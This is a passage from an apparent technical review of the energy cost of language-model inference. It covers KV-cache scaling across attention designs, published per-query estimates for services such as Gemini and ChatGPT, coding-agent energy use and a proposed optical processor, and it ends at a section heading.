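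The size of the increase is a less reliable guide to real services. The energy per token rose by 1.7 joules between answers of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, but reading the additional cache should take less than 0.1 joules. Vellaisamy and colleagues used PyTorch's basic "eager" mode rather than a serving program such as vLLM, and inefficient cache handling probably caused most of the rise.

### When a straight line fits

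In December 2025, Wang and colleagues found an almost perfectly straight line. On one A100, with idle power subtracted and a fixed 64-token prompt, the energy of a response was

E = (1.72 J × output tokens) − 6.48 J

with an R² of 0.999. This is compatible with a quadratic term, because the test conditions made that term tiny. The slope matches what their size formula predicts for a model of about 7 billion parameters that serves one request at a time. Such a model reads about 15 gigabytes of weights per token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cache for 2,000 tokens adds only 0.1 gigabytes, less than 1%. Wang and colleagues take the small intercept as evidence that prefill uses little energy, but prefill can't use a negative amount. A line fitted to points that curve slightly upwards would have a negative intercept, though so would one with a small measurement error.

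Wang and colleagues also lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the answer at 256. The energy stayed at about 440 joules, within 2%. By the energy equation, prefill for the longest prompt should have added about 20 joules, or 5%. The measurement may have missed some of this energy because they sampled the GPU's power every 100 milliseconds, and by their timings a prefill of that length takes about 64 milliseconds.

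An earlier study, *Towards Sustainable NLP* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about input and output from tests of ten models of up to 13 billion parameters on an A6000 GPU. For Mistral-7B, energy per request had a correlation of 0.95 with output length and 0.70 with input length. In separate tests of 100 to 400 input tokens and 1 to 25 output tokens, energy rose linearly with each length, and more steeply with output. These ranges are very short by current standards, but a prompt token also takes less energy than a generated one in longer requests, because prefill processes prompt tokens in parallel. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, the arithmetic for one prompt token takes about 0.01 joules, compared with 1.72 joules for a generated token without batching.

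A long prompt also adds to the energy used during generation, because the model rereads the prompt's cached keys and values for every token it generates. Coding agents are an extreme case. An agent sends the model a new request after each step, usually with the whole history of the session, and the service caches the history's keys and values so that it can skip most of the prefill. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code, nearly a billion tokens in total. Cached tokens made up 95% of the total, about 260 for every token generated. A typical request had 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens.

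They estimate that this request used 11.5 watt-hours, compared with 0.66 if reading the cache took no energy. The first figure is probably too high. It relies on correction factors that the group fitted to requests with 500 input tokens. For a model with 24 billion active parameters, these factors raise the energy for reading the cache to 53 picojoules per bit, while the measurements of Niu and colleagues imply 22 to 24 picojoules. The sizes of the Claude models are also guesses. Even if reading the cache took only a fifth of the estimated energy, it would still take more than the rest of the request. By the same method, starting each task with an empty context would have saved about 60% of the total energy.

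### Measured energy for different attention designs

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, August 2026) compares attention designs directly in tests on A100 GPUs. The study covers four models with contexts of 128 to 1,800 tokens and batch sizes of 1 to 8. Two use multi-head attention, as GPT-3 does, and two use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, as in Llama 3.1. Chkir and colleagues generated 200 tokens per run, repeated each run ten times and measured only decode.

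The cache sizes in the table come from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Rise in energy per token from 128 to 1,800 tokens, one request | The same rise, eight requests | Saving from batching at 128 tokens | Saving from batching at 1,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Multi-head | 197 kB | 18% | 146% | 84% | 67% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Multi-head | 393 kB | 17% | 145% | 85% | 66% |
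| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 106 kB | 4% | 28% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | Grouped-query, sliding window | 131 kB | 3% | 39% | 86% | 82% |

Chkir and colleagues emphasise their single-request results, which are the weakest part of the evidence. Their batching test repeated those measurements, and this time the energy rose by 10% for both Phi-3 Mini and Mistral-7B. Gemma used 2.33 joules per token at 128 tokens in one test and 3.67 in the other, a much larger difference than any effect of context.

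The results for eight requests are more convincing. Because the requests share the weights, the cache makes up more of the total and the differences between designs are clear. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about 0.08 joules for Gemma, 0.13 for Mistral, 0.22 for OPT and 0.51 for Phi-3 Mini. Their cache sizes follow the same order. Mistral has more than five times as many parameters as OPT but a smaller cache, and its energy rose more slowly.

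Chkir and colleagues partly credit Mistral's flat curve to its sliding window, which limits attention to the most recent tokens. But the window is 4,096 tokens long, and none of their sequences were much longer than 2,000, so the window can't have had any effect. The smaller cache from grouped-query attention is enough to explain the result.

### How attention designs change the slope

A model reads less cache per token of context if it stores less for each token, or if some of its layers ignore or summarise old tokens. The table applies the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit to five models with 16-bit caches. The models differ in size as well as design.

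| Model | Attention | Cache growth per token | Energy to read the cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Multi-head | 4,719 kB | 58 J per generated token |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 kB | 6.3 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Latent | 70 kB | 0.9 J |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sliding window in half the layers | 25 kB | 0.3 J |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Linear in three quarters of the layers | 25 kB | 0.3 J |

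**Grouped-query attention** divides the slope by the number of query heads that share each key and value. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is 16 times smaller than it would be with GPT-3's design. Each query head still does its own multiplications, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

**Latent attention** stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. DeepSeek-R1's list has 576 numbers, while separate keys and values for its 128 heads would need more than 30,000. During decode, the heads usually work directly on the compressed list. This takes more arithmetic than ordinary attention, but on current GPUs the reduction in memory traffic far outweighs it.

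**Sliding-window attention** stops energy per token from rising once the context is longer than the window. Most models use it in only some of their layers, because a layer with a window can't directly access tokens outside it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a 128-token window in 12 of its 24 layers, so its energy per token keeps rising with context, but at half the rate it would with full attention in every layer.

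**Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which the layer updates after each token. Such a layer uses the same energy per token at any context length, and its total energy for an answer grows in proportion to the answer's length. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text, so Qwen3-Next keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Those 12 layers account for all of its cache growth.

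A smaller cache also saves energy by leaving room for larger batches. With 170 gigabytes free for caches, a server could hold two full-length requests for Llama 3.1 405B, or 18 if the model's cache were as small as DeepSeek-R1's. The energy for reading the weights would then fall from 19 joules per token to about 2, a larger saving than the 5 joules saved by reading a smaller cache.

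## Gemini, ChatGPT and GPT-4o: energy per query in deployed services

Most of the recent figures for a short text query to a large chatbot service are close to 0.3 watt-hours. Google based its figure on measurements it has described in detail, OpenAI stated its figure in one sentence of a blog post, and people outside the companies calculated the others. Estimates for coding agents range from tens to hundreds of watt-hours per session, and all of them come from outside the companies that run the models.

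### Google's measurement of Gemini

The median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, as Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They recorded the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini, including those running the smaller models that classify, rank and route prompts. They then divided the energy used over a day or longer by the number of prompts.

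| Component | Wh per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host CPUs and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The total leaves out networks outside the serving machines, users' devices, data storage and training.

Google's breakdown helps estimate total energy from figures that cover only GPUs. In Google's active machines, CPUs and memory use 30% of the energy, which is between the 12% and almost 40% that other studies suggest for GPU servers. Total energy is about 1.7 times the accelerator energy. Applying that factor to the 0.21 watt-hours measured for Llama 3.1 405B gives 0.36 watt-hours, close to Microsoft's estimate of 0.39. The factor would probably be higher for an ordinary operator, because Google's average PUE is only 1.09.

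Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This makes it similar to a benchmark result from a busy server.

Elsworth and colleagues calculate Google's "median" by finding each model's average energy per prompt, ranking the models by it, and reporting the average for the model that serves the 50th-percentile prompt. The figure is therefore a model's average, not the energy of the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40% to one averaging 2.4, the reported figure would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would be 1.1.

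This definition also affects the 33-fold fall that Google reports between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. If the median prompt moved from a large model to a small one during the year, the figure would have dropped sharply without either model becoming more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues list smaller distilled models, such as Gemini Flash, among the likely causes, but they don't say which model served the median prompt in either year.

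### OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's calculation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman didn't say how OpenAI obtained the number, which equipment it covers or how long the answers are. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a number from the company but pointed out how much was missing. The average may also not be comparable to Google's median, because a few very long queries can raise a mean much more than a median.

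A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-4o has perhaps 400 billion parameters, of which a quarter are active, so each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 200 billion FLOPs.
2. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOPs.
3. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOPs per second but achieves about 10% of that in practice, so the answer occupies one GPU for about a second.
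4. Each GPU accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and data centre, and typically draws 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.

One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters in total, and it chose the higher figure to avoid underestimating the energy. The 500 tokens are also deliberately high, since a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens per response.

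The assumption of 10% utilisation has the weakest support, although it accounts for most of the result. At full utilisation, the answer would take about 0.03 watt-hours. Epoch AI supports the assumption with the price of Llama 3.1 405B. If providers ran rented H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, generating a million tokens would cost them about 22 cents, but they charged $3.50 on average. Profit margins could explain part of that gap.

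The measured energy of the same model provides another check on the 10% assumption. Eight H100s running it generate an estimated 1,900 or so tokens per second, which takes about 10% of their peak 8-bit speed, or 19% of the 16-bit peak that Epoch AI uses. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for a service that is not always busy, and perhaps a little pessimistic for one that is.

With other plausible assumptions, the result ranges from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours. Epoch AI also estimated 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 for one with 100,000, but noted that better algorithms could greatly reduce the energy needed for long inputs.

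The organisation has since published a higher estimate of about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) instead inferred hardware and energy use from the speed of commercial models. They estimate that GPT-4o uses 0.42 watt-hours for a 300-token answer.

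### Microsoft's simulation

Oviedo and colleagues calculate the energy of a query from the speed and power of a whole server:

E = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

The speeds, in tokens per second, cover all the requests the server handles at once, so they already include the effect of batching. They come from Nvidia's published benchmarks of fully loaded H100 servers. The simulation draws 10,000 random combinations of the other inputs from assumed ranges.

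| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Server | Eight H100s and up to 10.2 kW (ten H100s and 12.5 kW for DeepSeek-R1) |
| Power draw | Around 70% of the maximum, usually 40 to 90% |
| PUE | Usually 1.05 to 1.40 |
| Prompt | 500 tokens |
| Ordinary answer | Median of 300 tokens, half between 129 and 618 |
| Long answer | Median of 5,000 tokens, half between 2,040 and 9,717 |

For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median is 0.31 watt-hours per ordinary query, and half of the simulated queries fall between 0.16 and 0.60. The sample combines three open models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra 253B. A server drawing 7.1 kilowatts at a PUE of 1.2 would match the median if it generated about 2,300 tokens per second:

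1.2 × 7,140 W × 300 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 1,120 J ≈ 0.31 Wh

With long answers, the median rises to 3.91 watt-hours, and half of the queries fall between 2.15 and 7.05 watt-hours. Answers about 17 times as long use only 13 times as much energy, whereas in ML.ENERGY's measurements of Qwen 3 32B, answers 11 times as long used 23 times as much. The simulation uses benchmarks that stop at 4,000 output tokens and assumes a constant speed beyond that, although real servers slow down as their caches grow. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their long-answer figure too low.

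Measurements of long answers don't settle how large the underestimate is. For DeepSeek-R1, the simulation gives about 7.6 joules per output token for the whole data centre. ML.ENERGY's GPU measurements, converted from B200s to H100s, give 6.7 joules for R1 and 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design. The conversion multiplies the original results by 2.8, which adds considerable uncertainty.

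### Why earlier estimates were higher

The researcher Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT query used 2.9 watt-hours, which the press often rounded to 3. According to Epoch AI, de Vries started from a calculation by SemiAnalysis that assumed a 175-billion-parameter model on A100 servers, with 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query. De Vries also assumed the servers drew their maximum power.

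Answer length explains most of the difference from the newer estimates. The older estimate of 2.9 watt-hours over 2,000 output tokens works out to 5.2 joules per token, compared with 2.1 in the GPT-4o calculation. That is 2.5 times as much energy per token, for answers four times as long.

De Vries's figure is too low to be an estimate without batching, which is how Oviedo and colleagues classify it. Reading 175 billion 16-bit weights from an A100's memory for a single user would take about 37 joules per token, seven times as much as the figure allows. The figure may also have been reasonable for its time, since Google's reported improvement implies that its median prompt used 8 watt-hours in 2024.

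Other high figures come from tests without batching. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model used about 4 watt-hours per query in 2022 on a research cluster that handled one request at a time. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score also handles requests one at a time. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) shows the same effect on a desktop computer, where a 500-token answer from a 27-billion-parameter model takes up to 2 watt-hours, about six times OpenAI's average per query.

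Oviedo and colleagues conclude that prominent estimates of this kind overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. The ends of that range come from the International Energy Agency's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral 8x22B. Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but their inputs are public, so other researchers can check the calculation.

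| Source | Service or model | Wh per query | Output tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini, median prompt | 0.24 | Not disclosed | Measured, including idle machines |
| Altman | ChatGPT, average query | 0.34 | Not disclosed | Stated without a method |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 500 | Calculated from arithmetic |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.42 | 300 | Inferred from service speed |
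| Oviedo and colleagues | Open models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 | Median of 300 | Simulated for busy servers |
| De Vries | ChatGPT in 2023 | 2.9 | 2,000 | Calculated from maximum server power |

The first five figures agree less closely than they appear to. Oviedo and colleagues count Google's and OpenAI's figures as support for their model because both lie between 0.16 and 0.60, a range that spans almost a factor of four. It's also unknown whether the answers behind those two figures were close to 300 tokens long.

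### The dispute over disclosure

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, argues that Google and OpenAI have each given a figure for energy per query while revealing as little as possible. Neither company says how many tokens a typical query has, which model answers it, or whether it includes web searches or long research tasks. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) would be 8.6 joules per token for a 100-token answer but 1.7 for a 500-token one. Outsiders therefore can't compare this figure with measurements of open models.

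Elsworth and colleagues say they report the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts have very many tokens or go to models that serve few users at a time. Because their share changes a lot over time, a mean would not represent the typical user and would be hard to compare from month to month.

That is a fair reason to use a median for a single user's query, but a service's total energy depends on the mean. In Microsoft's simulation, the totals that Oviedo and colleagues give for a billion queries imply a mean of about 0.56 watt-hours for ordinary queries, before their allowance for idle capacity, compared with a median of 0.31. If one query in ten is long, the mean rises to about 1.3 watt-hours, while the median hardly changes.

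The figures also differ in what they count. Google's includes energy used by idle machines, while Microsoft's per-query figure doesn't. When Oviedo and colleagues calculate totals, they multiply by 1.31 to account for idle servers, uneven demand and networking. Applying this factor to their per-query figure would raise it from 0.31 to 0.41 watt-hours.

Some critics have asked the companies to take part in common tests. Sasha Luccioni, who helped create the AI Energy Score, told the Energy Institute that providers of closed models had not submitted their models or shared the data in another way. Sifted's *How green is your compute* reports that she tested over 100 open models but had trouble getting the large closed developers to join.

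Google argues against relying on such tests because open models are probably not the most efficient ones available, and because a large service can batch requests better than a benchmark does. Both reasons are plausible, and measurements with and without batching strongly support the second. A company could still publish token counts even if both are true. Epoch AI accepts that trade secrets may make disclosure difficult but thinks public confusion is not in the developers' interest either. Oviedo and colleagues concede that a single representative query hides the variation in length, and they recommend publishing ranges.

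The low figures also apply only to busy services. Uptime Institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) cautions that published benchmarks often reflect high utilisation, while companies that run their own models may have uneven demand and long idle periods. The claim that a short query to a major chatbot uses well under one watt-hour still looks sound, because measurements of large open models support it. The missing details matter much more for long queries and for estimates of total energy that multiply a median by the number of queries.

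Disclosure had improved little by late 2026. In September, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. In October, Adolf still relied on the 2025 figures from Google, Altman and Epoch AI. Mistral released a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model in July 2025, but the results Elsworth and colleagues cite from it are for emissions and water use (1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer).

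A US bill introduced in March 2026 would require data centres to report their energy and environmental effects, according to *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026). Reports for whole facilities would not be enough on their own to calculate the energy per query.

### CLEER's estimates of closed models

Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, who also worked on the AI Energy Score, founded the Sustainable AI Group. On 29 September 2026, the group released CLEER, its method of matching closed models to similar open ones. CLEER draws on tests of more than 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Unlike the AI Energy Score's tests, these vary the batch size and hardware.

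Sustainable AI Group reports that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold. On average, lighter models like Haiku and Terra needed only a little over a quarter of the energy of their makers' most capable tiers, which include Opus at Anthropic and Sol at OpenAI. Price was only a partial guide, because the cheaper model had the higher energy estimate in about one in five comparisons. *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?* (Saporiti, 2026) found that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates in the published data, which did not yet include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon.

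According to Saporiti, the matching relies on model speed. Speed is ambiguous because a larger model and a larger batch both slow each user's answer but have opposite effects on energy per token. Anthropic's high estimates could therefore partly reflect how the company runs its models. Testing open models at several batch sizes lets CLEER give a range for this uncertainty but can't remove it.

Google's models need a separate estimation method because outsiders can't measure the energy used by TPUs, Google's own chips. Sustainable AI Group bases its Gemini estimates on the accelerator energy that Google published, so they can't be used to check Google's figure independently.

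CLEER found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, while Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy for its median prompt. The two results are not directly comparable because CLEER tests models of many sizes on the same number of tokens, whereas Google's figure tracks the median prompt, even when a smaller model takes over answering it.

The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, which Sustainable AI Group describes as a US average. This alone makes its totals a third higher than they would be at Google's PUE of 1.09. According to Heatmap, Gamazaychikov hopes that companies that disagree with the estimates will respond with actual data.

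### Coding agents

The coding agent Claude Code logs exact token counts on the user's computer, but users still have to guess the energy per token. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, notes that Anthropic has released no energy figures per prompt or per token.

Couch analysed about a month of personal logs in January 2026. The median session had 24 requests and 592,439 tokens and used an estimated 41 watt-hours. A median working day, with several sessions running at once, used an estimated 1,300 watt-hours.

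The energy rates start from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 watt-hours for a 100,000-token input. Couch, who calls the estimate "napkin math", assumed that energy is proportional to Anthropic's prices. Anthropic charges five times the input price for output tokens and a tenth of the input price for cached tokens. This gives 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million input tokens and 39 per million cached tokens. The input rate equals 1.4 joules per token, about 14 times the energy needed for the arithmetic in a model with 100 billion active weights. This rate is probably too high, because GPUs run efficiently when they process long prompts.

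The August article, by Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe, describes much heavier use. Over eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model requests and 3.2 billion tokens. Three sets of energy rates, including Couch's, gave estimates of 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours for the total, with a best estimate of 170, or about 150 watt-hours per typed prompt.

The table compares these results with the estimate by Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues for a typical Claude Code request.

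| Source | Unit | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | Median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Skeptical Science | Median session | About 10 million | About 600 Wh | 60 |
| Skeptical Science | Eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Typical request | 0.15 million | 11.5 Wh | 75 |

One median session uses 15 times as much energy as the other, almost entirely because it has 17 times as many tokens. But the similar rates in the last column are weak evidence, because Couch and Hausfather both assume a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one.

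That assumption largely determines the result, since cached tokens made up 96% of Hausfather's total. At Couch's rate, they would account for about 120 kilowatt-hours. The energy equation gives a much lower figure for reading them. Each request averaged about 220,000 cached tokens and 900 output tokens. Over the eight weeks, reading the cache for every output token would take about 38 kilowatt-hours with a cache like Llama 3.1 405B's, or about 5 with one like DeepSeek-R1's.

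These two figures cover only the GPUs and leave out the effect of smaller batches. Even so, 170 kilowatt-hours is more likely to be too high than too low if Claude has a compressed cache, as many recent open models do. Hausfather allows for this in the lower bound of 70 kilowatt-hours by assuming that a cached token takes 1% as much energy as a new one.

In other estimates, agents also use far more energy than chat. Skeptical Science cites a 2026 paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed that gives 50 to 500 watt-hours for a task with 5 to 50 requests to a leading model. Sustainable AI Group finds that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. The 27-fold ratio is lower than Couch's 138, partly because Couch compares a session with a single chat query. Neuralwatt's result for Kimi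 K3, 320 watt-hours for one analysis task, falls within Watershed's range and is especially useful because it comes from a provider's own energy data.

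## The optical processor proposed for very wide models

On a digital chip, the arithmetic energy per token grows in proportion to a dense model's parameter count. Anderson and colleagues, the Cornell physicists who designed the hypothetical 4-quadrillion-parameter model, proposed a processor that multiplies with light to weaken this link. They estimate that the processor, which nobody has built, would use about 140 times less energy than an A100 for a pass through MT-NLG and about 8,500 times less for their largest model.

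### How the processor multiplies

The processor turns each number in a token's list into the brightness of a beam of light. It spreads copies of the beams over a panel of pixels, called a spatial light modulator, where each pixel's transparency represents one weight. Each pixel transmits a fraction of the light in proportion to its weight, which multiplies the two numbers. Lenses gather all the beams for one output onto a detector, which adds the products. The processor encodes each input only once, however many weights it is multiplied by, and the copying and adding take no extra energy.

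The amount of light needed depends on how precise the result has to be. Photons reach a detector at random, so their count varies by about its square root. To distinguish 255 levels, or roughly 8 bits, the detector needs about 255² photons, or 65,000. It needs the same number whether it adds up a thousand products or a million. The optical energy per MAC therefore falls as 1/d, where d is the width of the model, provided that wider models don't need more precise results.

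### The energy equation

For n tokens and a weight matrix with d inputs and k outputs, the energy is

E = (nd × E_load) + (nk × E_detect) + (ndk × E_hold) + (ndk × E_light)

The table lists the values that Anderson and colleagues assume, based on existing components running at 10 gigahertz. The last row applies to MT-NLG.

| Term | What it includes | Assumed energy |
|---|---|---|
| E_load | Reading a number from on-chip memory (2.4 pJ), converting it to an analogue signal (10 pJ), modulating the light | 12.4 pJ per input |
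| E_detect | Amplifying the signal (2.4 pJ), converting it to digital (3.2 pJ), writing it to memory (2.4 pJ) | 8.0 pJ per output |
| E_hold | Keeping the pixels at their settings | 0.002 fJ per MAC |
| E_light | About 14 photons | 0.002 fJ per MAC |

Loading and detection take far more energy per number than a digital MAC, but a large matrix has many MACs for each number that goes in or comes out. For each token, the weight matrices of one GPT-style layer load 7d numbers, detect 9d and perform 12d² MACs. Loading and detection then come to

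(7d × 12.4 + 9d × 8.0) ÷ 12d² ≈ 13/d picojoules per MAC

At MT-NLG's width of 20,480, this is 0.65 femtojoules, about 460 times less than the 300 femtojoules assumed for the A100. Attention reduces the overall advantage to a factor of 140.

The formula gives wide models a larger advantage than deep ones. In the 2023 preprint, Anderson and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 with all its parameters in a single layer would have an advantage of about 1,600, compared with about 80 for the real design. Such a shallow model would probably perform badly, though they leave open whether it would.

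The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that the benefit appears mainly at large model and batch sizes. The equation supports this for model size, but batch size matters only if the processor has to reload its weights, because otherwise every term grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### What the experiment and simulations tested

The Cornell prototype consisted of the display from a 2016 Google Pixel phone, a liquid-crystal modulator and a scientific camera. Anderson and colleagues used it to run about 10,000 dot products, one at a time, sampled from attention and feed-forward operations in the first and last layers of a trained Transformer of width 768. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.1% of the average output in the feed-forward blocks and about 6% in attention. When the researchers simulated the whole model with errors of this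 size, it predicted text almost as well as it did without them. Lowering precision to 5 bits for inputs and 7 bits for outputs also caused little loss in performance.

The experiment provides good evidence that a Transformer can tolerate the errors of real optics, but little evidence about energy use. The researchers used bright light and averaged repeated measurements to remove photon noise. For the feed-forward products, they kept only the 400 largest weights and added up the camera's pixel values in software.

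The claim about light comes from simulations of four 12-layer models with widths of 192, 384, 768 and 1,536. To match an 8-bit digital model, the narrowest needed 340 photons per MAC and the next needed 170. The number continued to fall roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. But with a different method of clipping extreme weights, the widest model again needed many photons.

The largest hypothetical model is 427 times as wide as the widest one simulated, so its estimate relies on a long extrapolation. But light accounts for little of the total energy. If the photons needed per MAC stopped falling at a width of 1,536, the advantage for MT-NLG would hardly change, and the advantage for the 4-quadrillion-parameter model would drop from 8,500-fold to about 4,600-fold.

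Handling negative numbers could reduce the advantage more. Brightness can't be negative, so the prototype split each product into four and combined the results. The energy equation reproduces the published advantages to within 10% without these extra steps, which suggests that the projections assume hardware that handles negative numbers directly, as some optical designs do. On hardware like the prototype, loading would take twice as much energy and detection four times as much, so the advantage for MT-NLG would fall to between 35 and 70.

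### A misplaced decimal

The holding energy in the table looks like an arithmetic mistake. Anderson and colleagues assume that a ten-megapixel modulator draws 2 watts and that each pixel performs 10 billion MACs per second. Two watts divided by 10¹⁷ MACs per second is 0.02 femtojoules per MAC, but both the preprint and the journal version give 0.002.

The projections also appear to use the smaller value. An 8,500-fold advantage over 300 femtojoules per MAC implies a total of 0.035 femtojoules per MAC. By the formula above, loading and detection for the weight matrices already take 0.020, so adding a holding energy of 0.02 would exceed that total. With the correct value, the projected advantage for the 4-quadrillion-parameter model falls from 8,500 to about 5,600. The figure for MT-NLG changes by less than 1%.

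The preprint's main text gives a holding power of 5.6 microwatts per weight, much higher than the 0.2 microwatts implied by 2 watts for ten million pixels. At 5.6 microwatts, holding the weights would take 0.56 femtojoules per MAC and limit the advantage to about 500 times for a model of any size. The journal version omits the 5.6-microwatt figure.

### Where to keep the weights

A pixel can hold only one weight at a time. Anderson and colleagues list how many ten-megapixel modulators each model would need, but their counts cover only the largest feed-forward matrix of one layer. The energy equation assumes that the processor loads all weights once and never changes them, which would take 3L times as many modulators.

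| Model | Modulators for the largest matrix | Modulators for all weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 61 | 17,000 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 168 | 53,000 |
| Hypothetical 2.4T | 671 | 240,000 |
| Hypothetical 4q | 170,000 | 410 million |

By comparison, the memory of about 30 H100s could store the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

Most of these modulators would be idle at any moment, because a token passes through the layers one after another. At full speed, the 2.4-trillion-parameter system would process 10 billion tokens per second, about eight times as many as all of Google's products handled in May 2026. The pixels draw power whether or not light passes through them, and 240,000 modulators at 2 watts each would draw about 480 kilowatts. The digital arithmetic for this model takes 0.72 joules per token at 300 femtojoules per MAC. Below about 670,000 tokens per second, holding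 the weights alone would use more energy per token than that arithmetic. For a hundredfold advantage, the system would need to process at least 67 million tokens per second, which a service with Google's traffic could reach but few others could.

Materials that keep their state without power would solve this part of the problem. In *SCARLET*, Karimi, Yang and colleagues simulate an accelerator that stores weights in a phase-change material, whose transparency stays fixed until a heater changes it. Storage space remains a problem, because each accelerator holds only 2.2 million weights, in 33 arrays of 256 × 256, on about 1,400 square millimetres of chip. The largest model they evaluate has 13 billion parameters and would need about 6,000 accelerators to keep all its weights in place.

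The alternative is to load the weights in chunks. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the processor's advantage, because it has to read and convert each weight again and reload the inputs for every chunk. If the processor has room for only 100 million weights, its advantage stops growing beyond a certain model size and then shrinks.

The loss depends on the energy needed to read off-chip memory. Anderson and colleagues assume 1 picojoule per bit. Reading and converting an 8-bit weight then takes at least 18 picojoules, or 9 femtojoules per MAC when 2,048 tokens share it, which limits the advantage to a factor of about 34. Karimi and colleagues assume 20 picojoules per bit for high-bandwidth memory, and the hardware measurements used for the H100 give 11.68. At these energies, the limit would be a factor of between 4 and 6.

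*Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (Na, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip that streams its weights from memory in this way. The chip's 2,048 × 3,072 pixels would process all 2,048 tokens of a GPT-3 prompt together. The calculated efficiency is 74 trillion operations per second per watt, or 27 femtojoules per MAC. This is about 11 times better than 300 femtojoules per MAC and nearly 100 times better than the A100's rated 16-bit efficiency.

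That figure probably leaves out the memory. It implies a total power of 170 watts, and reading the inputs and weights at the stated 5.12 terabytes per second and 3.4 picojoules per bit would take 139 watts. Na and colleagues say the digital-to-analogue converters use more power than any other component, so the 170 watts could not cover both the converters and the memory. With memory included, the chip would use about 49 femtojoules per MAC.

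The optical design suits sparse models less well than the wide dense models the Cornell group planned it for. With Cornell's values and all weights in place, loading and detection for one of Kimi K2.6's small experts would take about 65 times less energy than digital MACs at 300 femtojoules. For the weight matrices of the dense 2.4-trillion-parameter model, they would take about 900 times less. The sparse model would also need 100,000 modulators, and each token would use only 3% of them. According to the preprint, sparse designs do have one benefit, since they can avoid sending every input to every part of the system.

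### Attention has no fixed weights

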